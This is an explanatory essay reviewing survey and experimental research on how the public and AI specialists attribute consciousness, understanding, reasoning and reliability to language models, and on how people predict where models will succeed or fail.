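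The University of Waterloo's press release for the US survey, *Is AI conscious?* (2024), had a headline saying that most people answer yes. That is a generous reading, because it counts a rating of 2 as a yes. The meaning of a low rating is also unclear. *Tool or conscious entity?* (McKenzie, 2024), a student newspaper article, quotes Colombatto as saying that some of the 67% attribute only "a little bit of consciousness". Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* instead describes the scale as a measure of confidence. A rating of 10 could therefore mean a slight degree of consciousness or a one-in-ten chance of full consciousness.

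The 2024 sample of 410 people answered the same question, and 43% chose 1. The mean was 21.5 but the median was only 6, so half the participants gave a rating of 6 or lower, and the other half must have averaged a little over 40. Lay opinion in this sample was split between people who saw almost no consciousness in ChatGPT and people who took the possibility fairly seriously, so the claim that most people think ChatGPT is conscious doesn't describe either half well.

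Answers also depend on the question. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, participants rated how likely it was that a computer could ever become conscious, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). The average was 2.28. It would be odd for people to doubt that any future computer could be conscious but not rule it out for a current chatbot, unless many of the low ratings on the longer scale express doubt rather than belief.

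In the 2023 survey, people who used ChatGPT more attributed more consciousness to it. Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*, also found that among 123 South Koreans, more frequent use of chatbots and more knowledge of how language models work were both associated with a higher perceived likelihood of consciousness, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.34.

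The later US survey, by Colombatto and colleagues, complicates this because it asked separately about chatbots, digital assistants such as Siri, and "social AI" such as Replika, an artificial friend. Use of social AI predicted how much consciousness people attributed to ChatGPT, but use of chatbots or digital assistants had no detectable link to it. Here too, it is unclear whether the use or the attribution came first.

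### Taking advice from ChatGPT

Colombatto and colleagues also tested whether attributing a mind to ChatGPT affects what people do. Their participants answered 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population. After each answer, they saw what ChatGPT had supposedly chosen and could change their own answer. The advice actually came from ten people who had done the task earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy and format.

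Participants who rated ChatGPT higher on intelligence switched to its answer more often. Those who rated it higher on experience switched less often, though this relation was weaker. Perhaps, as the paper suggests, they thought an emotional adviser would be biased or unpredictable. The single rating of consciousness had a slight negative relation to switching, with strong evidence against a positive one. Yet people who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT also said they trusted it more in general, so measuring only stated trust would have led to the wrong conclusion about behavior.

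These links are correlations. The researchers did not change what anyone believed about ChatGPT, so they can't tell whether crediting it with intelligence makes people follow it. Enthusiasm for technology, or uncertainty about geography, might lead someone to do both.

Following the advice was sensible, even for the people who switched most and might be called over-reliant. The researchers had led participants to believe the adviser was ChatGPT, and a real chatbot would very likely have known that Germany has more people than Colombia. The advice they received was right 62.5% of the time, about as often as their own first answers (62.7%). Because each question had only two possible answers, one side was right in every disagreement, and each was right in about half of them. Participants switched in 58% of disagreements and gained almost nothing, with a final accuracy of 63.1%.

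A harsher criticism is that participants didn't notice how ordinary ChatGPT's advice was. Those who rated its intelligence after the task gave it 60, and those who rated it before the task gave it 58. Participants who happened to receive worse advice did not rate ChatGPT lower. However, participants never learned which answers were right, so they had little basis for judging the advice.

### Videos about machines, tools and companions

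Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI or computer science to watch one of three videos about language models, each under five minutes long, or no video. One video presented the models as machines and explained how they generate text. A second presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit, and the third presented them as possible companions with agency and intentions. The researchers based the videos on Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances, respectively. All three had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and explanation of how models learn from data.

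Participants then rated 40 capacities on the 7-point scale. The average was 2.76 after the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups. The companion video raised ratings of cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), but ratings of physiological capacities stayed close to 1. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers had generalized from what they heard.

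Watching the machine or tool video did not change these ratings, so a short explanation of the mechanism apparently doesn't make people less willing to attribute these capacities to language models. It may make them more confident, though. People who had watched any of the videos were more confident in their ratings than people who had watched none (4.95 against 4.47), and nothing suggests that they had become more accurate.

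Viewers of the companion video trusted the output of language models less than viewers of the tool video did (4.31 versus 4.77). This fits the earlier finding that attributing feelings to a system doesn't make people more willing to take its advice.

Nine months later, in August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and found the same effect on attributions. This time participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were correct and, independently of that, half contradicted themselves. For example, when asked whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, Theta might answer yes and then add that diving there is completely banned.

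Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and the videos made no overall difference. They agreed with 85% of its consistent answers and 62% of its inconsistent ones. They agreed with 80% of its wrong answers and 71% of its right ones, a difference that was not statistically reliable. They would be expected to have trouble detecting errors, because the researchers had picked questions to which few people know the answer.

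The machine video made people warier of contradictions. Its viewers agreed with 57% of the inconsistent answers and 87% of the consistent ones. If we treat the inconsistent answers as the ones to reject, these averages give a d′ of roughly 0.96, compared with 0.73 for the whole sample. So the video seems to have made people better at telling the two apart, not just more reluctant to agree. But inconsistent answers in this experiment were right as often as consistent ones, so rejecting all of them would have done as much harm as good. Wariness of contradictions is probably more useful with real chatbots, if their contradictions tend to accompany mistakes.

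Seeing Theta's answers also lowered some attributions. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who rated cognitive capacities after the questions gave an average rating of 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who rated them before. The tool group showed a similar drop, although the difference across all groups was not significant. Participants in the country task showed no such change after equally mediocre advice. One plausible reason is that they had no way to tell from a one-word answer like "Germany" that it was wrong, whereas people reading Theta's paragraphs could notice contradictions.

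### Wording and cues

Many researchers worry that everyday phrases such as "the model thinks" mislead the public. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They gave participants seven or eight pages of news and explanatory articles about language models or recommendation systems, and asked them questions before and after reading. One version of an article said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

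The full sample was 815 people. The researchers compared 13 outcomes, including views on who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, and whether it will replace human workers. The evidence favored no meaningful difference between the wordings for 12 outcomes and was inconclusive for the other. Participants' opinions could still change, since a separate group of 97 who read articles about the dangers of AI became clearly more negative about its effect on society.

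This doesn't contradict the result of the companion video. The video made substantive claims about agency and intentions, whereas Hou and colleagues varied only the wording of their claims. They also didn't ask anyone to rate a model's mind. Their closest question was whether AI will be as good as human doctors and teachers in 10 to 20 years. Human-like wording could still affect how much understanding people attribute to a model, or could have an effect only after years of exposure.

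What a model writes about itself seems to matter more. Kang and colleagues took 99 passages from conversations with Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, and scored each on eight features, such as fluency, logical reasoning and knowledge. Their 123 participants rated how conscious the AI seemed in each passage. The researchers then estimated which features predicted each participant's ratings.

Features of the model's text reliably predicted how conscious 82 participants rated it. Self-reflection, where the model described itself as a distinct entity or discussed its own internal states, had a significant effect for 39 of them, and expressions of emotion did for 35. Both mostly raised the ratings. Displays of knowledge also had a significant effect for 39 people but mostly lowered the ratings. A chatbot that explains tax rules may therefore seem less conscious than one that discusses whether it enjoys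 its work. A developer could presumably make a model seem more or less conscious by changing how it talks about itself, without changing what it can do.

People didn't all respond to the same cues. Fluent writing made the AI seem more conscious to one group and less conscious to another, perhaps because some readers take polish as a sign of a mind and others as a sign of a product. Kang and Kim (2026), in *AI models as consciousness attributors*, draw attention to these opposite effects, which an average would hide.

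### Whether laypeople over-attribute

Researchers often say that laypeople over-attribute minds to chatbots. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, for instance, states that conversational AI systems tend to elicit "high attributions of consciousness". That description fits a sizable minority, but it is hard to reconcile with a median of 6 out of 100. Still, Colombatto and Fleming found even the overall rates somewhat surprising, because experts in neuroscience and consciousness science consider it highly unlikely that language models are conscious.

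By that standard, a person who answers 80 is over-attributing, but a person who answers 6 and means a 6% chance hardly disagrees with the experts. The standard is also weaker than it sounds. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *AI and Consciousness* that neither the experts nor anyone else knows whether AI systems are conscious or soon will be. If he is right, the people who answered 1 may be as overconfident as the people who answered 100.

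The way people talk is no better as evidence. In interviews in the United States and India for *Where Information Comes From*, a study by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, many people spoke of what chatbots "know", "understand" or "think". They had no clear vocabulary for what chatbots do, so they used the words they use for people. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that users consistently attribute beliefs and goals to artificial agents while acknowledging that the agents have none. Dennett would see nothing wrong with this, as long as it helps users predict what the system will do.

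For intelligence, the claim is mostly untested. Nobody can say whether a rating of 59 out of 100 for "planning" or "reasoning" is too high, because the scale isn't tied to anything a model does. The trend doesn't suggest that people are becoming more credulous. In the two experiments by Chen and colleagues, average ratings of five cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 to 5.22 between November 2024 and August 2025, while the models were improving. The researchers screened the two samples slightly differently, which may account for some of the drop.

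*A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (Cun, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared lay judgments of reasoning with a reading of the text itself and found errors in both directions. The researchers gave 129 students at a Chinese university two short passages arguing about why Chinese children lack critical thinking skills, one written by a student and the other by Wenxin Yiyan, a chatbot made by the Chinese company Baidu. The chatbot's passage was well organized but cited research that didn't exist. The student's passage was vivid and full of familiar examples, but its reasoning was poor.

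Nobody told the participants which text the chatbot had written, but about nine in ten guessed correctly. Just over half rated the student's logic higher, and about a quarter rated the chatbot's higher. Those who preferred the chatbot's text tended to take its invented studies for real evidence. Those who preferred the student's text dismissed sound parts of the chatbot's argument and mistook the student's smooth writing for logic.

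Four of the six classes heard a 30-minute lecture on logical argument before scoring the texts. They gave the chatbot's text about the same score as the other two classes did (3.46 and 3.56 out of 5) but scored the student's text lower (3.78 against 4.20). The lecture seems to have made them less charitable to the human writer, although the classes also differed in level and subject.

Cun and colleagues conclude that readers' existing opinions of AI's logical ability influence their ratings. A second study with 233 volunteers found a statistical link between the two, but it supports this conclusion less strongly than they suggest. Participants seem to have answered the questions about AI after reading the texts, so a good or bad text could have shaped their opinions. The paper's table of averages, as printed, shows the opposite relation, probably because its columns are mislabeled. The study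 also used only one pair of texts, and the researchers decided which arguments were sound.

The claim that laypeople attribute too much to language models is most convincing for reliability, where their beliefs can be checked against facts. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyzes an August 2025 poll of 2,301 US adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research. Only 51% knew that "hallucination" means that an AI system makes things up. Some of the rest may have known about the problem but not the word, since 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind. People who used chatbots did slightly worse than people who didn't (49% against 52%).

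The poll also asked what a chatbot is doing when it answers a question. The largest group, 45%, said it looks up the exact answer in a database. Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human writes each answer. Only 28% chose the answer the poll counted as correct, which was that it guesses which words should come next based on patterns it has learned. Regular users did no better, at 27%.

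Familiarity with AI has grown quickly, but hearing about a product or using it evidently doesn't tell people how it works. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026. The share who had heard a lot about chatbots had risen from 28% in 2024 to 44%. About three in ten named chatbots as the first technology that AI brought to mind, and only 8% named robots or science fiction.

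The poll's answer key is a little too simple. Many chatbots can search the web before they answer, so "looking up" is partly true of some replies, and "guessing words" leaves out the later training that Millière and Buckner emphasize. Still, a language model has no database of exact answers, and someone who thinks it does has less reason to check a quotation or court case that the model may have invented.

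The same belief also implies that the model understands nothing. A person who thinks of a chatbot as a faster library catalog might rate its reasoning at zero and still copy its answer into a report unchecked. Telling her that the chatbot doesn't understand would not help, since she already thinks so.

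## What specialists say, and how far they differ from the public

Surveys since 2020 have found that AI researchers and philosophers disagree about which mental capacities to attribute to machines that handle language well, and the split depends on how the question is worded and who answers. Only a few studies have asked specialists and the public the same questions. Those studies mostly concern whether people attribute consciousness to machines, which is close to attributing understanding but not the same.

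### Language researchers in 2022

The idea that researchers split evenly over machine understanding comes from a survey of people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked them in May and June 2022, half a year before the release of ChatGPT, whether they agreed with each of 32 statements. One was that "some generative model trained only on text" could, with enough data and computing power, "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51% agreed.

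Researchers could agree with the statement even if they thought the models of 2022 understood nothing, as long as they believed that a big enough successor might. Those who disagreed were making a stronger claim, close to Bender and Koller's, that no amount of text would ever be enough. The paper's abstract describes a split over "whether language models understand language", which sounds as if the question was about the models of the day.

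Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use the word as they thought the field should use it. Many complained that this made the questions harder, although no more than 5% called any of them ill-posed. According to Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), Keyon Vafa, a coauthor of the study of potemkins, judges understanding by whether a model can reliably demonstrate a world model, a stable but flexible framework that lets it generalize and reason in unfamiliar conditions. A respondent who used that standard would have been answering a different question from one who followed Searle.

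Agreement rose to 67% for a model that also learned from other data, such as images or sensor readings. This fits Bender and Koller's concession that such data might supply some of the meaning missing from text. Only 36% agreed that text-based tests could, even in principle, measure how well a model understands language. So at least about one in seven respondents apparently thought that a model could learn to understand language from text alone, but that text-based tests couldn't measure that understanding.

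The even split also depends on who answered. In the United States 61% of respondents agreed, compared with 31% in Europe, and 58% of men agreed, compared with 37% of women. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional society. If they had made up 35% of respondents too, and the rates of agreement among Americans and non-Americans had stayed the same, overall agreement would have been about 45%. The survey counted answers from 327 people, about 5% of those eligible, and more than a third of them had heard of it through Twitter.

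Respondents who agreed with the statement about understanding were more likely to think that recent progress was leading toward artificial general intelligence, or AGI (a correlation of 0.42), and less likely to think that the field put too much effort into making models bigger (−0.35). Michael and colleagues suggest reading the answers as something between sincere belief and a signal of which camp the respondent belongs to. That seems right, because respondents could define "understanding" as they liked.

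### Philosophers on the Chinese room

Most philosophers don't build AI systems, but some are trained in the question of what understanding is. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a survey of philosophical views from October and November 2020, which 1,785 of the 7,685 invited philosophers completed. About a thousand gave an opinion on Searle's Chinese room. Of these, 67% accepted or leaned toward "doesn't understand" and 18% "understands", while 15% gave some other answer.

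Philosophers' answers about the Chinese room are far more lopsided than the language researchers' answers, but they don't show that two-thirds of philosophers deny understanding to chatbots, because they don't specify what fails to understand. A philosopher who thinks that the man understands no Chinese but the whole system does could reasonably have chosen either answer. Another might think that the room fails because it has no senses, and might judge a system with a camera differently. Most respondents were also not specialists in the subject. The survey let them list several areas of expertise, and 355 listed the philosophy of mind, while only 25 listed the philosophy of computing and information.

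The same survey asked philosophers which kinds of things are conscious. Only 3% accepted that the AI systems of 2020 were, and 82% rejected it. For future AI systems, 39% accepted it and 27% rejected it. Evidently, many philosophers who denied that the systems of 2020 were conscious did not rule out consciousness in future ones.

Progress in AI since 2020 therefore affects the two results differently. Searle's argument applies to any program, so better programs give a philosopher who accepted it in 2020 no reason to change her mind. But a philosopher who thought that AI in 2020 was simply too crude to be conscious may have changed his mind several times since.

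### Researchers two years after ChatGPT

*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed survey of specialists alone. It collected answers from 303 researchers in NLP, machine learning, neuroscience, cognitive science and other fields between November 2024 and January 2025. About 29% agreed that current systems based on language models are intelligent, and only 3% agreed strongly, while 31% strongly disagreed.

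Respondents also picked from a list the animals and machines they would call intelligent. Almost everyone picked human adults. The share who picked chatbots such as ChatGPT fell between the shares for ants and amoebas.

Only 40% of them expected later systems built on similar technology to be intelligent. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* describes another survey, in which more than three-quarters of AI researchers doubted that scaling up current methods would be enough for AGI. That is a forecast about a research strategy, and someone could share the doubt while thinking that today's models understand a great deal.

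Højer and colleagues then asked which abilities current systems lack. Of the respondents, 59% chose reasoning, 58% planning and 54% generalization, but only 36% chose understanding. This seems odd at first, because it is hard to see how a system could understand things without being able to reason about them.

The questionnaire's wording explains much of this. It asked respondents about "language understanding", which the paper's tables shorten to "understanding", and left them to interpret the term, but it defined reasoning as logical inference. A researcher could consistently believe that language models understand language but can't reason, just as a law student can follow every sentence of a judgment and still be unable to work out what it implies for the next case.

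The other 64% did not necessarily credit the models with understanding. Respondents ticked the abilities they thought were missing, so an empty box could mean that they thought the system had the ability, weren't sure, or had stopped reading the list carefully. Embodiment, meaning having a place in the physical world, was also on the list, and 47% left it unticked even for systems like ChatGPT. Only 57% considered language understanding relevant to intelligence, so some of the rest may have skipped it when asked what current systems lacked. The 36% is best read as a minimum for the share who would deny understanding if asked directly.

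Højer and colleagues read the later survey's result as a change since 2022, when language researchers had split evenly, but the comparison is loose. The 2022 statement was about what some future model might learn from text alone, while the later question was about what current products lacked, and many of those had learned from images as well. Respondents in 2022 had to agree or disagree unless they opted out, but in the later survey they could just leave a box empty. The 2022 results covered only people with at least two recent papers at the field's main venues, while the later survey was open to neuroscientists, philosophers and students. The change disappears if we compare the later figure with the 2022 statement about models that learn from more than text, since 33% disagreed with that statement and 36% ticked the box.

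About 77% of senior researchers disagreed that current systems are intelligent, whereas 48% of postdocs and 56% of students agreed that they are. Since 29% of all respondents agreed, students and postdocs must have been a minority of the sample, and a younger sample would have looked less skeptical. Senior researchers may have learned from experience, or they may be attached to the ideas they grew up with, and a single survey can't show which explanation is right.

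Agreement that the systems are intelligent also varied by field. Among computational linguists, 14% agreed, compared with 27% of those who named AI as their main field and about 45% in cognitive science and computational social science. Human-computer interaction was the only field in which a majority agreed, but it had only eight respondents.

About 16% of respondents said they aimed to create intelligent technology, and this group was more likely to call current systems intelligent. Researchers who document or criticize technology's effects on society were more likely to strongly disagree that current systems are intelligent. Either the goal or the belief could have come first, since people who think intelligent machines are within reach have a good reason to try to build one. These links were all fairly weak, at 0.16 to 0.27 on a scale where 1 means that group membership fully determines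 the answer.

The models that respondents had in mind are now old. In May 2026, a model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt, though that July Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* still called the science of AI reasoning "far from settled". A researcher who ticked "reasoning" as missing in December 2024 might not tick it now, or she might still tick it because she has decided that solving open problems isn't what she meant by reasoning.

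### The same forecasts from both groups

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and 825 US adults the same questions about subjective experience (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). They defined it as "the ability to experience the world from a single point of view", including perceiving and feeling, so a system could understand tax law without having it.

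Some respondents estimated the probability that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by certain dates. For 2024, the median was 1% among researchers and 5% among the public. The public's figure is close to the median rating of 6 out of 100 that Colombatto and colleagues found for ChatGPT that summer, which supports the view that many low ratings on their scale reflected doubt. The groups differed more at the upper end, where the top quarter of estimates started at 25% among the public and 10% among researchers.

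The median probability researchers gave was 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100, compared with 30% and 60% among the public. The remaining respondents named the year by which the probability would reach a given level, and the median year for a 50% chance was 2050 in both groups. When Dreksler and colleagues combined the two kinds of forecast, they found no significant difference between researchers and the public.

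The public and researchers did differ on a separate question, the chance that no AI system will ever have subjective experience. The public's median estimate was 25% and the researchers' was 10%. If laypeople were simply readier to see minds in machines, they should have rated machine experience as more likely than researchers did on every question. Instead, they were slightly readier to believe that the systems of 2024 had subjective experience, but less ready to believe that any machine would ever have it.

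Each group also overestimated the other's optimism. Researchers typically guessed that the public's median year for a 50% chance was 2040, and the public typically guessed that the researchers' was 2035, but both medians were 2050. Researchers who worry that laypeople are easily fooled by chatbots may be overestimating how much laypeople differ from them.

The samples are better than most, but they have limits. Only 6% of the invited researchers took part, despite the offer of a $50 voucher. But the invitation mentioned AI and not subjective experience, so people with strong views on machine minds had no special reason to sign up. The researchers had all published in 2022, but they didn't necessarily work on the most advanced systems, and few of them are likely to have had training in the science of consciousness. The public sample matched the US population on age, sex, ethnicity and politics,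 but it came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and its users are presumably more at ease with technology than average.

### Which tasks need experience

Specialists and the public differed much more clearly when Dreksler and colleagues asked which tasks an AI system would need subjective experience to do as well as a skilled human. For 8 of the 13 tasks, the table gives the share who said subjective experience was necessary.

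| Task | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Serving as a therapist | 43% | 68% |
| Acting as a fair judge | 33% | 61% |
| Writing a complex book | 34% | 56% |
| Composing evocative music | 27% | 46% |
| Acting as a teacher | 23% | 38% |
| Chatting convincingly online | 21% | 31% |
| Developing a scientific theory | 25% | 31% |
| Composing a top-40 song | 13% | 24% |

The gap between specialists and the public was 28 percentage points for judges and 25 for therapists, but only 7 for scientific theories. Both groups thought commercial success required less of an inner life than artistic depth did. Among the public, 26% said a machine would need experience to write a bestseller, less than half the share who said so of a complex book.

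These beliefs affect what people conclude from a good performance. Suppose a researcher and a layperson both read a transcript in which a chatbot helps a grieving man as well as a good therapist would. If the researcher shares the majority view in her field that therapy doesn't require subjective experience, she can credit the chatbot with skill at therapy without concluding that it feels anything. A layperson who believes that therapy does require experience has to conclude either that the chatbot feels something, which risks over-attributing experience, or that what it did wasn't as good as therapy, which risks under-attributing competence. Two laypeople with the same belief could therefore reach opposite conclusions as the systems improve.

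The groups also differed over how much an AI system's own opinion should count in deciding whether it has subjective experience. Among the public, 48% rated that opinion as very or extremely important, compared with 34% of researchers. The researchers' figure is surprisingly high, since developers can shape what a model writes about itself.

### Thought, consciousness and creativity

Dreksler and colleagues found the public slightly more inclined than researchers to credit current AI with experience. Loakman and Lin later surveyed 76 AI practitioners (academics and industry professionals) and 212 members of the public in 2025 for *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), and found the public much less inclined to credit AI with anything.

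They asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 5, whether AI is "capable of thinking and being conscious." They concluded that both groups largely dismissed the idea, with about half of all respondents rejecting it strongly. This summary hides a sizable difference between the groups, since the average rating was 2.22 for practitioners and 1.44 for the public. At least 56% of the public respondents must have chosen the lowest rating to produce an average that low.

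The question also joins two claims, so a practitioner who thinks that models reason but feel nothing has no good answer. She might choose 1 because she thinks consciousness is absent, or 3 as a compromise. Practitioners are probably more used to separating the two claims, so some of the gap could reflect how each group read the question rather than what they believe about machines.

The two groups differed most on creativity. Among the public, 74% strongly rejected the idea that AI systems can be creative, compared with 32% of practitioners, and the averages were 1.50 and 2.53. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may define creativity as producing new combinations of ideas, which language models plainly do. Many other people may reserve the word for work that expresses its maker's intentions or life. If so, the two groups could agree on how good and original a poem is and still disagree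 about whether the AI that wrote it is creative.

The samples are a more serious problem. Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, social media, industry contacts, Reddit and a site where people exchange survey answers. Most respondents were European, over half were born between 1981 and 1996, and 30% of the "public" worked in technology outside AI. Of the public group, 83% rated AI's current effect on society as negative, compared with 46% of practitioners. Only 10% of the public group were positive about the long-term effect, compared with 17% in a Pew Research Center survey of US adults. Practitioners were also less positive than Pew's experts, at 33% compared with 56%.

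Answers to a question about training data suggest that Loakman and Lin's volunteers were unusually hostile to AI, which may have made them less willing to call it creative. Only 4% of the public in their survey thought that companies should be able to train models on publicly available data without explicit consent, compared with 31% of practitioners. Tech Brew (2025) reports a different survey of AI researchers, in which 20% of the UK public would let companies train on any publicly available data, compared with 25% of researchers in industry. Academic researchers agreed with the public. The gap was therefore 27 points in the first survey and 5 in the second, though the questions were worded differently.

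### How large the gap is

Specialists and the public differ little on whether AI is conscious now, and which group gives the higher estimate varies by study. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, researchers put the probability for 2024 at 12% on average, and the public put it at 16%. That gap is about a sixth of the standard deviation within either group, so whether someone is an AI researcher barely predicts their answer.

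Loakman and Lin found larger gaps. If we picked one practitioner and one member of the public at random, the practitioner would have given the higher rating about 65% of the time for thought and consciousness, and about 73% for creativity, counting ties as half. If the groups didn't differ, the figure would be 50%. But these results come from 76 practitioners and an unrepresentative sample of the public, so I put much more weight on Dreksler and colleagues' larger and more carefully drawn samples.

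 The largest well-supported difference concerns whether work like therapy and judging needs an inner life, where the groups were 25 points apart or more.

Specialists differ among themselves about as much as they differ from the public. Language researchers in the United States and those in Europe were 30 points apart on whether a text-only model could ever understand language. Students and senior researchers were about 33 points apart on whether current systems are intelligent. The comparison is rough because these questions differ from the ones that both specialists and the public answered. Still, a study of only European professors and a study of only American students could find gaps in opposite directions between "experts" and the same public.

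Neither comparison included a separate question about understanding or reasoning. Laypeople rated ChatGPT's intelligence at 59 out of 100 on average, and 59% of researchers said that current systems lack reasoning. These figures don't necessarily show a sharp disagreement, because the first is an average rating on a scale and the second is the share of researchers who ticked a box. A layperson who rated ChatGPT's reasoning at 59 might well have ticked that box too.

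### Why opinions can't show who is right

Even a large, well-measured gap between specialists and the public wouldn't show which side was mistaken. By specialists' own account, the measurements that would make them the natural authority mostly don't exist. In Højer and colleagues' survey, 62% said that no current test adequately measures intelligence, and most of the language researchers surveyed in 2022 denied that text-only tests could measure understanding even in principle.

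Agreement between the groups wouldn't settle the matter either. Researchers and the public both give machine experience a 50% chance by 2050, but the public may have picked up its forecast from researchers quoted in the news, in which case its agreement isn't independent evidence. The researchers' own forecasts are educated guesses, since nobody has yet confirmed a case of machine experience.

People also keep their opinions about AI systems after those systems have been replaced. A senior researcher who denied in late 2024 that language models could reason may have been right about the models she had used but wrong about the ones released a year later. A student who disagreed with her may have been wrong at the time but look prescient now. Only their predictions about a particular system could show which of them judged it better.

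## Predicting where a model will succeed or fail

People rarely test a model on everything they might use it for, so they try it on a few tasks and guess how well it will do on the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind these guesses the human generalization function. It takes a question, a model's answer to it and a second question, and returns how likely a person now thinks the model is to answer the second question correctly.

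Guesses about where a model will succeed matter because people give a model the tasks they expect it to do well. Suppose two models can answer every arithmetic question. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not the simpler single-variable kind. People who try the first model soon learn to use it only for arithmetic, where it is always right. People who see the second model handle multivariable calculus will probably trust it with single-variable calculus too, and it will get those questions wrong. The second model then makes more mistakes in use, even though it is at least as good as the first on every question.

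Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey to find out how people generalize. Participants saw a question and estimated how likely a language model was to get it right. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two collections of tests for language models, on subjects from law to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change anyone's estimate for the other. So they trained BERT, a small 2018 model, to find pairs that probably would change someone's estimate, and used more of those. They collected 18,972 examples.

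BERT's predictions suggest that people change their minds more often after seeing a wrong answer (46% of the time) than a right one (32%). For example, people who see a model get a basic question about color wrong expect it to fail at chemistry too, but a correct answer doesn't raise their opinion of its chemistry. That inference from failure would be sensible for a student, but Llama-2, a 2023 model, correctly worked out an economic quantity and then failed at basic arithmetic. It also correctly tracked which soccer players had swapped positions in one puzzle but not in another that was almost identical.

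### Why a stronger model can score worse

Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched the models' answers. If y is 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 when it doesn't, and b is the person's estimate that it will, the score for one question is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

The weight α sets how heavily the model's wrong answers count. Someone with a given α should use the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The researchers divided each model's total by the highest total it could have reached, so scores run from 0 to 1.

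At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models (0.569). At the 99% threshold, it had the worst (0.379), below the much smaller Alpaca (0.392). Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence, which is most dangerous where mistakes have serious consequences.

The scores support a weaker conclusion, that people could foresee GPT-4's mistakes no better than Alpaca's. When α is 99, nearly all the weight falls on questions that the model got wrong, so a score of 0.379 means that people gave GPT-4 roughly a 62% or 63% chance of being right on the questions it failed, compared with about 61% for Alpaca. Because the researchers compared each model with its own best possible score, GPT-4 gets almost no credit at this threshold for failing fewer questions. People's failure to foresee its mistakes is a real problem, but a hospital would still be unwise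 to switch to Alpaca. The estimates of what people believed also came from BERT, which was trained on participants' judgments of an unnamed model.

### What is hard for people

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) suggest in *Human Learning about AI* that people make these bad guesses because they expect AI to find hard what humans find hard. They tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of them right and a sample of people got 67%, but a problem's difficulty for people was unrelated to whether ChatGPT solved it.

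The researchers paid 911 participants to predict ChatGPT's performance accurately and another 222 to predict a random person's. When the share of people who failed a problem was 10 points higher, predictions fell by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. The drop for ChatGPT should have been close to zero. Participants evidently realized that a machine might differ from a person, but they adjusted only about halfway. They also lost more faith in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than a hard one, and were more impressed when it solved a hard problem than an easy one.

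In a second experiment, 117 participants assigned each of 60 problems to a human or an AI and learned after each one whether their choice had solved it. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best policy was therefore to assign easy problems to humans and hard ones to the AI. But someone who sees the AI do well on hard problems may assume it is the better choice for easy ones too.

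For half of the participants, the AI had a name and seemed to type its answers. Of these, 34% chose it for everything and 55% chose the best policy. Among those shown the same AI as a "black box" with no human touches, 15% chose it for everything and 73% chose the best policy. These figures are rough, since each group had fewer than 60 people. Choosing the AI for everything also made only a small difference to the results. On ten problems of each kind, the best policy would yield 14.4 solutions on average, compared with 13.2 for the AI alone and 10.1 for humans alone.

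Human standards can also make people give up on a good system. Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website, sometimes misreads questions. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some of its real mistakes, which were all equally useless as answers, though some were more understandable than others. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install one is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. Parents who saw the less understandable mistakes lost more trust in Dewey, and 39% of them asked for a link to it, compared with 49% of the others. Most of Dewey's answers are very useful, so many of the parents who turned it down were probably under-attributing.

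ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and a current model would presumably solve nearly all 414 problems. But people also used humans as a guide when predicting a later model. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose when acting for a user, and their average predictions were substantially closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. An earlier paper on abilities rather than choices, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated, and still expect this after seeing evidence against it.

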